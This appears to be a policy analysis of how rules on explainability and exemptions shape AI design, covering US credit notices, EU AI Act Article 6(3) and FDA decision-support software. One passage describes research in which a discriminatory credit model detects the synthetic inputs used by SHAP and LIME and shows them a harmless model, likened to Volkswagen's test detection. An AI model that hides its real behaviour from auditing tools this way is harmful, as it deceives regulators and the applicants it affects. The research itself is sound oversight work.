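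The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The new rule removes liability for practices that are neutral on their face but harm one group more than another, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from a consumer-law centre that opposes the rule, both list these three changes. None of them concerns the notice. But the first may still affect model design, because lenders had needed to know which factors caused gaps between racial groups, which gave them another reason to prefer models they could inspect.

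### From points to reasons

When a lender refuses an applicant for scoring too low on a scorecard, it can find the main reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark. Regulation B's official commentary lets the lender use the average for all applicants or the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

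| Factor | Applicant's record | Points | Average, all applicants | Points lost | Average, just passed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | Over 70% of limit | 15 | 40 | 25 | 36 | 21 |
| Oldest account | Under 3 years | 10 | 30 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Late payments | One in two years | 45 | 60 | 15 | 57 | 12 |
| Recent applications | One | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 | −3 |
| Total | | 85 | 145 | 60 | 122 | 37 |

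High card balances are the main reason with either comparison group. The second reason is the short credit history if the lender compares the applicant with everybody, or the late payment if it compares them with people who just passed. A lender that gives only two reasons could therefore lawfully send either notice.

This works because the points are just added together. High card balances earn 15 points whatever else is in the applicant's file. In a complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies financial technology, gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments matter much more if the applicant owes over $200,000.

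Suppose such a model predicts a 4% chance of default for someone with neither problem, 7% with late payments alone, 5% with a large mortgage alone, and 16% with both. If we add the late payments first, they account for 3 percentage points and the mortgage for the other 9. If we add the mortgage first, it accounts for 1 point and the late payments for 11. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over every possible order, which gives 7 points to the late payments and 5 to the mortgage. A notice that names both factors is accurate, but it leaves out the effect of combining them, which adds 8 of the 12 points. FinRegLab points out that naming the combination could also mislead, because the borrower might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

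With hundreds of factors, there are too many orders to calculate, so SHAP, the most popular software for this method, estimates the values from a sample of them. A rival method, LIME, also gives post-hoc explanations. It fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one applicant and reports the simple model's weights.

### Making a complex model behave

A complex model can also learn that more of a factor raises risk in one range and lowers it in another. If its data contain a few people with five late payments who happened to repay, it might rate five late payments as safer than four. If the lender then refused someone with four and blamed the late payments, the notice would be absurd, since one more late payment would have improved their score.

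A monotonic constraint prevents a credit model from raising an applicant's score for having more late payments. The developer specifies the constraint, and the training program enforces it. Many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. While building each tree, the program rejects any split that would give a better score to the branch with more late payments, and it keeps later splits from undoing this. Since no tree raises the score for more late payments, their sum doesn't either.

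In a neural network, a factor affects the predicted risk along many paths through layers of intermediate sums. Its influence along each path has the same sign as the product of the weights on that path. Suppose late payments feed two intermediate sums with weights of 2 and −1, and these feed the predicted risk with weights of 3 and −4. The products are 6 and 4, so more late payments can only increase the predicted risk. If the last weight were 4 instead of −4, the second product would be −4, and another late payment might lower the predicted risk for some applicants.

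In 2018 Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, introduced a constrained network of this type called NeuroDecision Technology, designed to produce reasons for each score. A lender can get reasons from a constrained network by setting one factor to its best value, leaving the others unchanged, and recording how much the score improves. The constraint guarantees that this change never makes the score worse. Factors can still interact, though, so the problem of deciding how much the late payments and the mortgage each contributed to the score remains.

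### What lenders chose

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) uses interviews and working groups with lenders, vendors and consumer advocates to describe how lenders responded. Some constrained their models so that people could understand them, some kept complex models and added post-hoc explanations, and some did both. Large banks and online lenders had done most of the switching to machine learning. Blattner and Spiess, who worked with FinRegLab, write that many other lenders hesitated, or adopted machine learning in ways that limited much of its value, because they were unsure whether they could explain the results well enough to comply with the rules.

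So transparency rules influenced design, but interviews can't establish how many lenders took each route or how much of the caution was due to the notices. Fair-lending law also made lenders examine individual factors, and banks have to follow supervisors' guidance on checking their models. The notice duty has applied to all lenders for decades, so there is no exempt group for comparison. Lenders might have kept their scorecards for years without the duty.

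The duty to give reasons probably discouraged complex models most at small lenders, which make few of the loans. Small banks mostly rely on credit bureau data and on models from outside vendors, and FinRegLab reports that they lack the staff and money to supervise those vendors. A large lender can pay once for a system that explains its model and spread the cost over millions of applications.

### What large lenders gain, and whether the reasons are right

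Blattner and Spiess tested credit models on about 650,000 records of people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, using half to train the models and half to test them. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. A logistic regression, the traditional method behind scorecards, scored 0.820 with 44 factors, while an XGBoost model, which is built from decision trees, scored 0.871 with 652 factors.

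Vendors of credit software contributed six more models, which scored between 0.844 and 0.871. One was an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints on 187 of its 192 factors. Another used only 20 factors and a proprietary method meant to make it easier to interpret. The results are anonymous, but the range of scores means that neither of these two can have been more than 0.027 behind the best. The constrained model seems to have lost little accuracy. The 20-factor model is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't check how easy it is to interpret.

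Blattner and Spiess then tested the explanations. They took 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model gave more than a 10% chance of default and treated them as refused. They used software from several vendors, along with free tools, to identify the four main reasons for each refusal. Nobody knows the true reasons in a model with hundreds of factors, so they had to check the explanations indirectly.

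In one test, researchers looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on the four factors given as reasons. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should refuse the lookalikes too. The complex models would have accepted only 4% of the lookalikes when the reasons were the factors SHAP found most harmful to the applicant. With LIME's reasons they would have accepted 28%, not much better than the 33% for factors chosen at random. In the other test, the researchers improved the four factors as far as was realistic. The predicted chance of default fell by about 4 percentage points with SHAP's reasons but rose by about 1 point with LIME's.

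Some of the tools based on SHAP did worse because they ranked factors by the size of their effect in either direction. Such a tool can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal, and the applicant has no way to notice. The withdrawn circular's footnote about validating explanations addressed this risk.

The tests have limits. The data provider had hidden the names of some factors, so the vendors couldn't turn their results into the wording of real notices. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard charity helped pay for the work. Also, nobody had designed the models to deceive the explanation software.

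In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a discriminatory model can be hidden from SHAP and LIME. These tools feed a model slightly altered, artificial versions of an applicant and measure how its output changes. The artificial applicants often look unlike any real person, so Slack and colleagues added a second program to detect them. It sent real applicants to a model that discriminated openly, for example by race, and artificial ones to a harmless model. The explanations then described the harmless model. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. One of the data sets was about credit. Volkswagen's software worked in a similar way, by recognising when a car was undergoing a laboratory test. An ordinary lender has little reason to go this far, but a regulator can't rule it out by reading the explanations alone.

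### When would a simple model be the better rule?

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse whether a regulator should insist on simple models or allow complex ones and check an explanation. In their model, a lender builds the score and the regulator wants something a little different, such as a score that still works in a recession. The regulator can only examine a few factors. If it limits the lender to a model with just those factors, it controls the whole score but loses whatever the other factors would have predicted. If it allows a complex model, it can control how the model treats the factors it examines and has to accept the rest. The regulator should then allow the complex model if:

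error in summarising the disagreement < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model

A simple credit model and a check on a complex one each use only a few factors. Suppose the regulator's ideal model has 500 factors, and the best version with five factors has an error of 10. The lender's complex model might differ from the ideal mainly in how it treats home-equity credit lines, which might be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. If a check on five well-chosen factors catches most of this disagreement and leaves an error of 2, the regulator should allow the complex model. If the disagreement is instead spread over hundreds of factors and the check leaves an error of 15, the simple model is better.

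Blattner and colleagues find that the regulator should usually look at the factors on which it and the lender are most likely to disagree. Most explanation software instead reports the factors that best summarise a model's overall behaviour.

In a test on credit bureau data, a lender's unrestricted model approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Limiting the lender to a very simple model only reduced the gap to about 3.5 points and made predictions considerably worse. Keeping the complex model and checking a general explanation of it reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and checking an explanation aimed at the racial gap almost eliminated it.

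This result assumes that the explanation describes the real model, but Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender could prevent this. It also assumes that the regulator knows where it disagrees with the lender and cares about the disagreement. Under the 2026 amendments to Regulation B, the CFPB no longer treats an unintended racial gap as a violation. An explanation that helps a regulator judge a whole model may also give a refused applicant little information about their own case.

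Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance who they are. She also finds that when the data consist of meaningful factors, as credit records do, skilled developers can usually make an interpretable model about as accurate as a complex one. Her team did this in a 2018 home-equity loan competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO.

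Rudin would forbid a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule she suggests would require a company that wants to use a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. That would make the choice visible without banning black boxes, but a company that prefers one has little reason to work hard on the alternatives it reports.

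Companies that sell complex models disagree. Zest AI's *Model Explainability Reexplained* (2025) argues that the company can give accurate reasons for a machine-learning model's refusals, and attributes the case for "so-called 'interpretable' models" to older companies defending their business. Zest AI also has an obvious commercial interest, and its main evidence is its own experiment. Others in the industry make the better point that a supposedly interpretable model can also be too complicated to follow, as when a single decision tree has 50 or 100 layers.

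Much of the dispute depends on which simple model is compared with the complex ones. Blattner and colleagues used a linear regression on a few key factors, which is a weak baseline. In the earlier test, the 20-factor model was at most 0.027 behind the best. That gap could still be worth a lot of money to a lender with millions of customers, and more accurate models may also let lenders approve people with thin credit histories. A lender will accept the loss of accuracy only if explaining the complex model costs more, and good explanation software has reduced that cost.

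### What the European rulings add

The EU's GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect someone, and it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which had argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, applicants would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank doesn't know how the score works and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

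After this ruling, an agency can't escape the rules just because a bank employee formally approves each refusal. Any lighter category for software that only assists a human has the same problem, since the human may simply follow the output. The EU AI Act also treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

In February 2025 the Court decided what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret has to show the information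 to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

Telling applicants how different data would have changed the result is more useful than an American notice. The applicant in the scorecard example needed 35 more points. If card balances below 30% of the limit earn 60 points instead of 15, paying the cards down would have raised the score to 130 and secured the loan. If a clean payment record earns 75 points instead of 45, having one would have raised the score only to 115. The American notice could list both factors without showing that only the lower balances would have been enough.

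Complex models make this kind of explanation much harder to give. Blattner and Spiess also asked vendors to find realistic changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. For the complex models, the proposed changes often weren't enough unless they involved many factors or were impractically large, because each factor has so little weight. A rule requiring lenders to give every refused applicant a realistic route to approval would therefore favour simple models more strongly than the American duty does. The Court didn't go that far. It said such information could be sufficient, and left companies free to explain their models in other ways.

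## What does the EU AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks reward?

Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so the maker of a scoring system has to meet the Act's main safety and documentation duties. These duties apply to a simple scorecard as much as to a neural network, as long as the scorecard meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that play only a small part in a decision, including those that perform "a narrow procedural task", which sounds as if it favours narrow AI.

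### How a system becomes high-risk

The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment. Annex III covers eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It names particular uses in each area, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates during recruitment.

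According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), Annex III's list of uses is exhaustive, so most AI in its eight areas isn't subject to the high-risk duties, even without an exemption. For example, a program that tells new employees about company policies and training schedules relates to employment, but Annex III doesn't list that use.

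A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its manuals, advertising and technical documents. If a company sells a general assistant as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out the high-risk uses in Annex III, the European Commission would count those uses as intended. A vendor whose website shows a recruiter comparing applicants with its chatbot can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by forbidding that use in the terms of service. Developers therefore have a reason to market a system for a limited set of tasks, even without the exemption in Article 6(3).

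The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and later extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* It had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even the final version won't be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

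### The four conditions

A system with an Annex III use is exempt if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files or turning free text into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by making a written decision clearer without changing its outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's own example is a tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
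- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching documents.

All four conditions assume that such a system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, which the Act's recitals explain as having no impact on the decision's substance. Providers don't have to prove this separately, and the European Commission accepts that an exempt system may still carry some risk. But the Commission interprets each condition narrowly and in light of this assumption, because the exemption is an exception to rules that protect people's rights.

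To qualify for the exemption, a developer often has to withhold the output that customers would value most. Under the condition about improving finished work, software may flag a contradiction in an official's finished decision or link the decision's conclusions to the evidence, but it no longer qualifies if it offers a substantially different solution. A tool that looks for departures from past decisions may show how a new decision differs, but it may not infer criteria from the old ones and propose a new assessment. A preparatory tool may supply the relevant law, but not a recommendation on the case.

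A provider can't earn the exemption just by having a person make the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. How people use a system matters only as evidence that the system's own task is small. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's tiers would count lower autonomy directly in a system's favour.

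A system that meets one of the exemption's conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting how people will behave is profiling, but grouping them by age or height isn't necessarily. This rule alone would disqualify a scorecard for personal loans, however small its part in the lender's decision.

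### Four versions of a CV tool

Suppose a vendor sells recruitment software to a company that gets 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. The vendor could build it in four ways:

| Design | What the software does | Result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts files | Puts each application in the folder for the right job and marks duplicates | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Extracts fields | Copies degrees, employers and dates into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt, as a narrow procedural or preparatory task |
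| Flags anomalies | Looks for inconsistencies, either in past hiring decisions or in applicants' records | Can be exempt for past decisions; high-risk if it assesses applicants |
| Ranks candidates | Scores applicants and lists the best ones for each job | High-risk |

The sorting tool is the easiest case, but it would lose the exemption if it sorted applications into folders called "useful" and "less useful". The Commission regards labels like these, as well as scores and rankings, as value judgements.

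The field extractor qualifies because it doesn't evaluate anybody. The European Commission describes a very similar tool as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory work. The citation is probably a mistake, and it makes no difference to the vendor, since a tool needs to meet only one condition to qualify.

The extractor is harder to distinguish from a tool in the draft that the Commission classifies as high-risk. That tool searches CV databases using a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the extractor's database for people with five years' experience and a knowledge of German also gets a list of matching candidates. The Commission presumably distinguishes software that finds candidates from software that only makes CVs searchable, but the result is the same for an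 applicant who isn't on the list.

The extractor's mistakes can also affect who gets hired. If it misreads the dates on 3% of the 2,000 CVs, 60 applicants may be missing from searches that should include them. High-risk systems have to meet accuracy requirements, but the exempt extractor doesn't. The Commission's view that such a tool has no material impact on selection is therefore right only if the tool works well.

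The Commission would exempt the vendor's anomaly detector if it audited past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data and only after the recruiters had finished. If it did this during recruitment and also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics, it would be profiling them and would be high-risk. It would also be high-risk if it searched applicants' records for unexplained employment gaps and labelled some people risky, because it would be profiling the applicants. A tool that checks whether an applicant's law licence appears in the official register, and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", is exempt.

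The ranking tool is high-risk even if recruiters can ignore its scores. The Commission points out that recruiters would use the scores as a primary input, and that low rankings could exclude women or people with disabilities. Appreciably influencing the decision is enough, even if the tool doesn't determine who gets the job.

### Joining exempt tools together

A vendor might try to avoid the duties by splitting a ranking tool into small procedural parts. The Commission would prevent this by treating the parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. It applies the same principle to agentic systems. An agent may extract fields from CVs, check licences and book interviews, and each task is exempt on its own. If the agent also uses the fields and the licence checks to decide whom to invite, the whole chain is high-risk. A separate calendar program that only finds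 a time for candidates a recruiter has already chosen stays exempt.

The draft isn't entirely clear about how the exemption applies to agents. One paragraph removes it from linked systems only if they together serve a high-risk purpose. Another could mean that any tool loses its exemption by being part of an agentic system. The first rule would give developers a reason to limit what an agent's combined actions can decide, while the second would give them a strong reason to keep procedural tools out of agents.

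The customer may also do the joining, as when an employer connects the exempt extractor to a general chatbot and asks it for the best 20 applicants. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, so the employer might have to meet duties written for software companies. The vendor would presumably keep its exemption if it hadn't promoted this use. Regulators would then have to find many employers instead of one vendor.

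### Narrow tasks and narrow systems

The ranking tool is a narrow system, so Aguirre would give it a safe harbour, but the EU Act classifies it as high-risk. A vendor could build the field extractor on one of the most capable general models and still qualify for the exemption, because Article 6(3) depends on the system's intended task, not the model behind it.

The two approaches differ because they address different harms. Aguirre worries mostly about systems that people can't control, and a program that only ranks CVs is unlikely to escape human control. Annex III is about people who lose a job, a loan or a visa because of a machine's judgement, a harm that even a very simple program can cause. The exemption gives developers a reason to leave the judgement to a person, but no reason to train a narrower model or one whose workings people can follow.

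### How a provider claims the exemption

A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. Before putting the system on the market, it must document the intended purpose, why Annex III covers the system, which of the four conditions the system meets, and why it doesn't profile people. The provider also has to enter the system in a public EU database. National authorities can ask for the document and, if they disagree with the provider, order it to comply with the high-risk rules. They can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. In Germany, the main authority is the Federal Network Agency, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

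Claiming the exemption is far easier than persuading the EPA's pesticide committee or getting a safety case approved, as Aguirre would require. The EU's approach puts little burden on honest providers, but nobody checks a claim before the product reaches customers.

The exemption also frees a provider's customers from the duties for users of high-risk systems. Some customers would otherwise have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and notify the authorities of the results (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Future of Life Institute). Customers might therefore pay more for an exempt product, which would increase the provider's reward for qualifying.

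### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempt systems. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both reinstated the requirement, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It keeps registration but reduces the information providers must submit. Providers must still document their decision that a system is exempt.

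Registration helps outsiders find out whether the exemption changes designs. Without it, only the companies would know how many products they had claimed the exemption for. A researcher could use the register to look for vendors who sold a ranking tool one year and registered a field extractor the next. A journalist could ask why a registered tool seems to do more than its vendor claims.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Until the others appear,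 a vendor can only guess what the full duties will cost, and therefore how much the exemption would save it.

The Omnibus gives vendors of high-risk systems another way to avoid the duties for a while. If they put a system on the EU market before 2 December 2027, they can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor could launch a ranking tool in November 2027 and later discover that it is unfair to older applicants. If the fix requires a significant redesign, making it will trigger all the duties the vendor had avoided. This rewards vendors for leaving a product unchanged, even when a change would make it safer.

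### Did lawmakers intend to steer design?

The drafting history suggests that lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden on firms more than to change what firms build. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption, so every system with an Annex III use was high-risk. In 2022 the Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In 2023 the Parliament wanted a system to count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. Providers who thought their system posed no significant risk would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. The final Act has the four conditions but doesn't let an authority object in advance.

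The draft guidelines also describe the exemption as a means of keeping classification proportionate, and don't mention encouraging developers to build less influential systems. But the Commission expects firms to respond to the exemption, since its rule about joint outputs is meant to stop them from avoiding the duties "by system design".

Sandra Wachter, who studies law and technology at the University of Oxford, argued in a 2024 article on the Act's loopholes that lobbying had weakened it, leaving far-reaching exceptions, too much self-certification and weak oversight. Article 6(3) has the features she criticises. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and saves money if it does, and the authorities see its reasoning only if they ask. Her criticism is strongest for borderline products like the field extractor. A vendor that openly sells rankings would have trouble registering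 them as clerical work, because its advertising would contradict that description.

Industry has a good argument for some exemption. Without one, a program that spots duplicate visa documents would carry the same duties as a program that recommends which visas to refuse, and small firms might stop making the simpler ones. Requiring prior approval of every claim to the exemption would bring back some of the delay and cost. Some bodies think the Commission's draft reaches too far even with the exemption. Sixteen arbitration institutions, including the International Chamber of Commerce's court, warned in July 2026 that the draft could put duties on the wrong organisations when arbitrators use AI, according to Mondaq.

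The number of products the exemption might cover is hard to estimate. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies were using. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and about 40% could not be clearly classified, so the share of high-risk systems in its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study came out before lawmakers had agreed the final text, including the four conditions, so it is weak evidence of how many systems would qualify today. The Commission's examples should settle many of the unclear cases, but some will stay open, as the CV tools show.

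Uncertainty about whether a system is exempt can affect its design. A cautious vendor may remove more functions than the exemption requires, to be sure of staying exempt. A less cautious one may keep the borderline functions and wait to see if an authority objects.

### Will firms redesign products to qualify?

It is too early to look for products that firms have redesigned to meet Article 6(3), because the rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027. The switching condition from earlier suggests what to expect. Suppose the high-risk duties cost a vendor €250,000 a year, and each customer would pay €2,000 a year more for recruitment software that ranks candidates. A vendor with 300 customers earns €600,000 a year from the ranking function and will keep it. A vendor with 80 customers earns €160,000, so it will remove the function and sell a sorting and extraction tool instead.

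On these figures, the exemption would change small vendors' products but not the largest ranking tools, which affect the most applicants. The large vendors would at least have to meet the high-risk requirements. The small vendors' customers would still have 2,000 applications to get through, and some would probably paste the extracted fields into a chatbot. The exemption makes hiring safer only if recruiters then judge the candidates themselves and do it better than the ranking tool would have.

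Colorado could have provided earlier evidence. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. The law exempted systems for narrow procedural tasks and systems that detect patterns in past decisions, using wording close to two of the EU's four conditions. It had no equivalent of the other two, and it did not deny the exemptions to systems that profile people.

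A firm that sold the same recruitment software in Denver and Berlin could therefore have faced different exemption boundaries. A tool that polished a recruiter's finished report fits the EU's condition about improving human work, but in Colorado it would have avoided the law's duties only if it counted as a narrow procedural task or wasn't a substantial factor in the hiring decision. Colorado's legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before its duties had taken effect, so no vendor had to decide whether qualifying for the exemption was worth a redesign.

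## Should systems whose reasoning can be checked face lighter rules?

The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks depends on how little a system contributes to a decision. US medical law exempts software that contributes much more, such as a ranked list of cancer drugs, if a clinician can check the grounds for the ranking. Some AI researchers want the reasoning of the most advanced models to stay checkable too, and the medical rule gives some idea of how a legal category might encourage this.

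### The Cures Act exemption

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device in US law, so its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, took some of this software out of the definition of a device. The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

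1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
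4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The prescription checker from the earlier example could qualify. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions and medication errors among its examples of exempt software, as long as clinicians can see what the alerts are based on. The small firm would then need no safety case. After a public comment period, the health secretary can bring a type of software back under the device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

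The exemption depends on a program's inputs as well as on whether its reasoning can be checked. A program that analyzes a scan is a device however well it explains its output, while one that analyzes the radiologist's written report on the same scan can be exempt. Similarly, a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, which rules out the exemption. The exemption therefore also gives developers a reason to use simpler inputs.

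### From the 2022 reading to the 2026 revision

In an early draft, the FDA wanted clinicians to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own, according to *Genetic database software as medical devices*. The final 2022 guidance was strict in other ways. Exempt software could only offer a list of options, so a program that gave one answer was a device, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA also excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, which critics said had no basis in the statute's conditions. The guidance did not cover tools for patients and caregivers, according to the National Law Review.

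The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program can now recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Under the 2022 version, its developer had a reason to add weaker alternatives just to make a list.

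This tolerance is less secure than the exemption. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a product the FDA chooses not to regulate differs legally from a product that isn't a device. The guidance is not binding, so the FDA could change its mind without an act of Congress and start regulating products designed to qualify for the tolerance as devices.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains that the FDA kept its limit on time-critical software but moved it from the condition about recommendations to the condition about independent review. The FDA reasons that a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems can therefore fall outside the device rules, but one that predicts a heart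 problem in the next 24 hours is a device.

### How much a clinician must be able to see

The FDA recommends that developers identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show clinicians what is known and what is missing for the particular patient. It accepts machine learning as a possible method. A doctor can review the evidence behind a recommendation without following the computation, so the condition doesn't require the kind of interpretable model Rudin would want for high-stakes decisions.

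Two of the FDA's examples show how small the difference between an exempt product and a device can be. Both programs match a patient's diagnosis and demographics against a database of clinical studies and produce a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt, but the depression program is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings on the drug labels. Its developer could probably add these features without changing the ranking method.

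A third program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, would be harder to fix. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but they don't tell doctors enough about its inputs, whether they tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. To fill the last gap, they would have to explain the model itself, much as US lenders must give reasons to applicants they refuse. Covington notes that developers of complex algorithms may still struggle to be transparent without making their software hard to use.

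Australia has had a similar exemption since 2021, but without the review condition. According to *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, software qualifies if it only supports recommendations to professionals, doesn't directly process images or signals from other devices, and isn't meant to replace clinical judgement. An Australian developer can therefore keep the basis of its software's recommendations hidden and still qualify, so products sold only there would be a useful comparison for studying whether the American condition changes designs.

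### Do developers respond, and do clinicians check?

Lawyers have noticed the incentive. The firm Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to design their software around the FDA's guidance and, above all, to invest in labelling and interfaces that support independent judgement. This advice shows what the exemption rewards, but not how many developers followed it or would have built the same interface anyway.

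The evidence on clinicians is also weak. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*, which covers medicine for older people, offers a judgement rather than a measurement. It warns that developers can easily blur the line between software that recommends and software that drives a decision, and that doctors may then rely heavily on tools that no regulator has reviewed.

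The law can't settle the matter because the legal test depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, so a tool can qualify even if busy doctors never open the sources it links to. The FDA recognises the danger of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and cites a 2004 aerospace engineering conference paper on time-critical systems. Outside emergencies, it assumes that clinicians who have the time and training to review the basis for a suggestion will do so.

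The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often doctors check a program's recommendations. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations at each of two hospitals, and 50 are wrong at each. If doctors at the first hospital check half of the recommendations and notice 80% of the errors in that half, they catch 20 errors and 30 reach patients. If doctors at the second check only a tenth and notice errors at the same rate, 46 reach patients. The FDA would treat the program the same way in both hospitals.

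### Language models that give device-like advice

Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania and two colleagues tested whether general language models would give only the kind of advice that keeps software exempt from the device rules. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, they presented GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 with simulated cases, as a clinician might, and asked for more advice as each case developed. They ran every combination five times because the models give different answers to the same question. Even when shown one or more examples of exempt answers, the models gave device-like advice, especially in emergencies.

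In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended extra oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested an intravenous catheter, which only a trained clinician should place. The developers don't have to follow the device rules because they don't sell these models for clinical decisions, although clinicians use them that way.

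Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may follow instructions better. The FDA has also relaxed its position on single recommendations since the study came out in March 2025, but a product that gives advice in emergencies would still count as a device. Weissman also criticises the rule, because neither "time-critical" nor understanding "the basis" of a recommendation is clearly defined. He suggests that the FDA could create a route for authorising general decision support, though he doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

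*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) goes further and argues that language models fail the condition about independent review. A rationale that a model writes after its answer is another output, not the reasoning that produced the answer. A citation may be invented or may not support the claim, and a doctor can find out only by checking every source.

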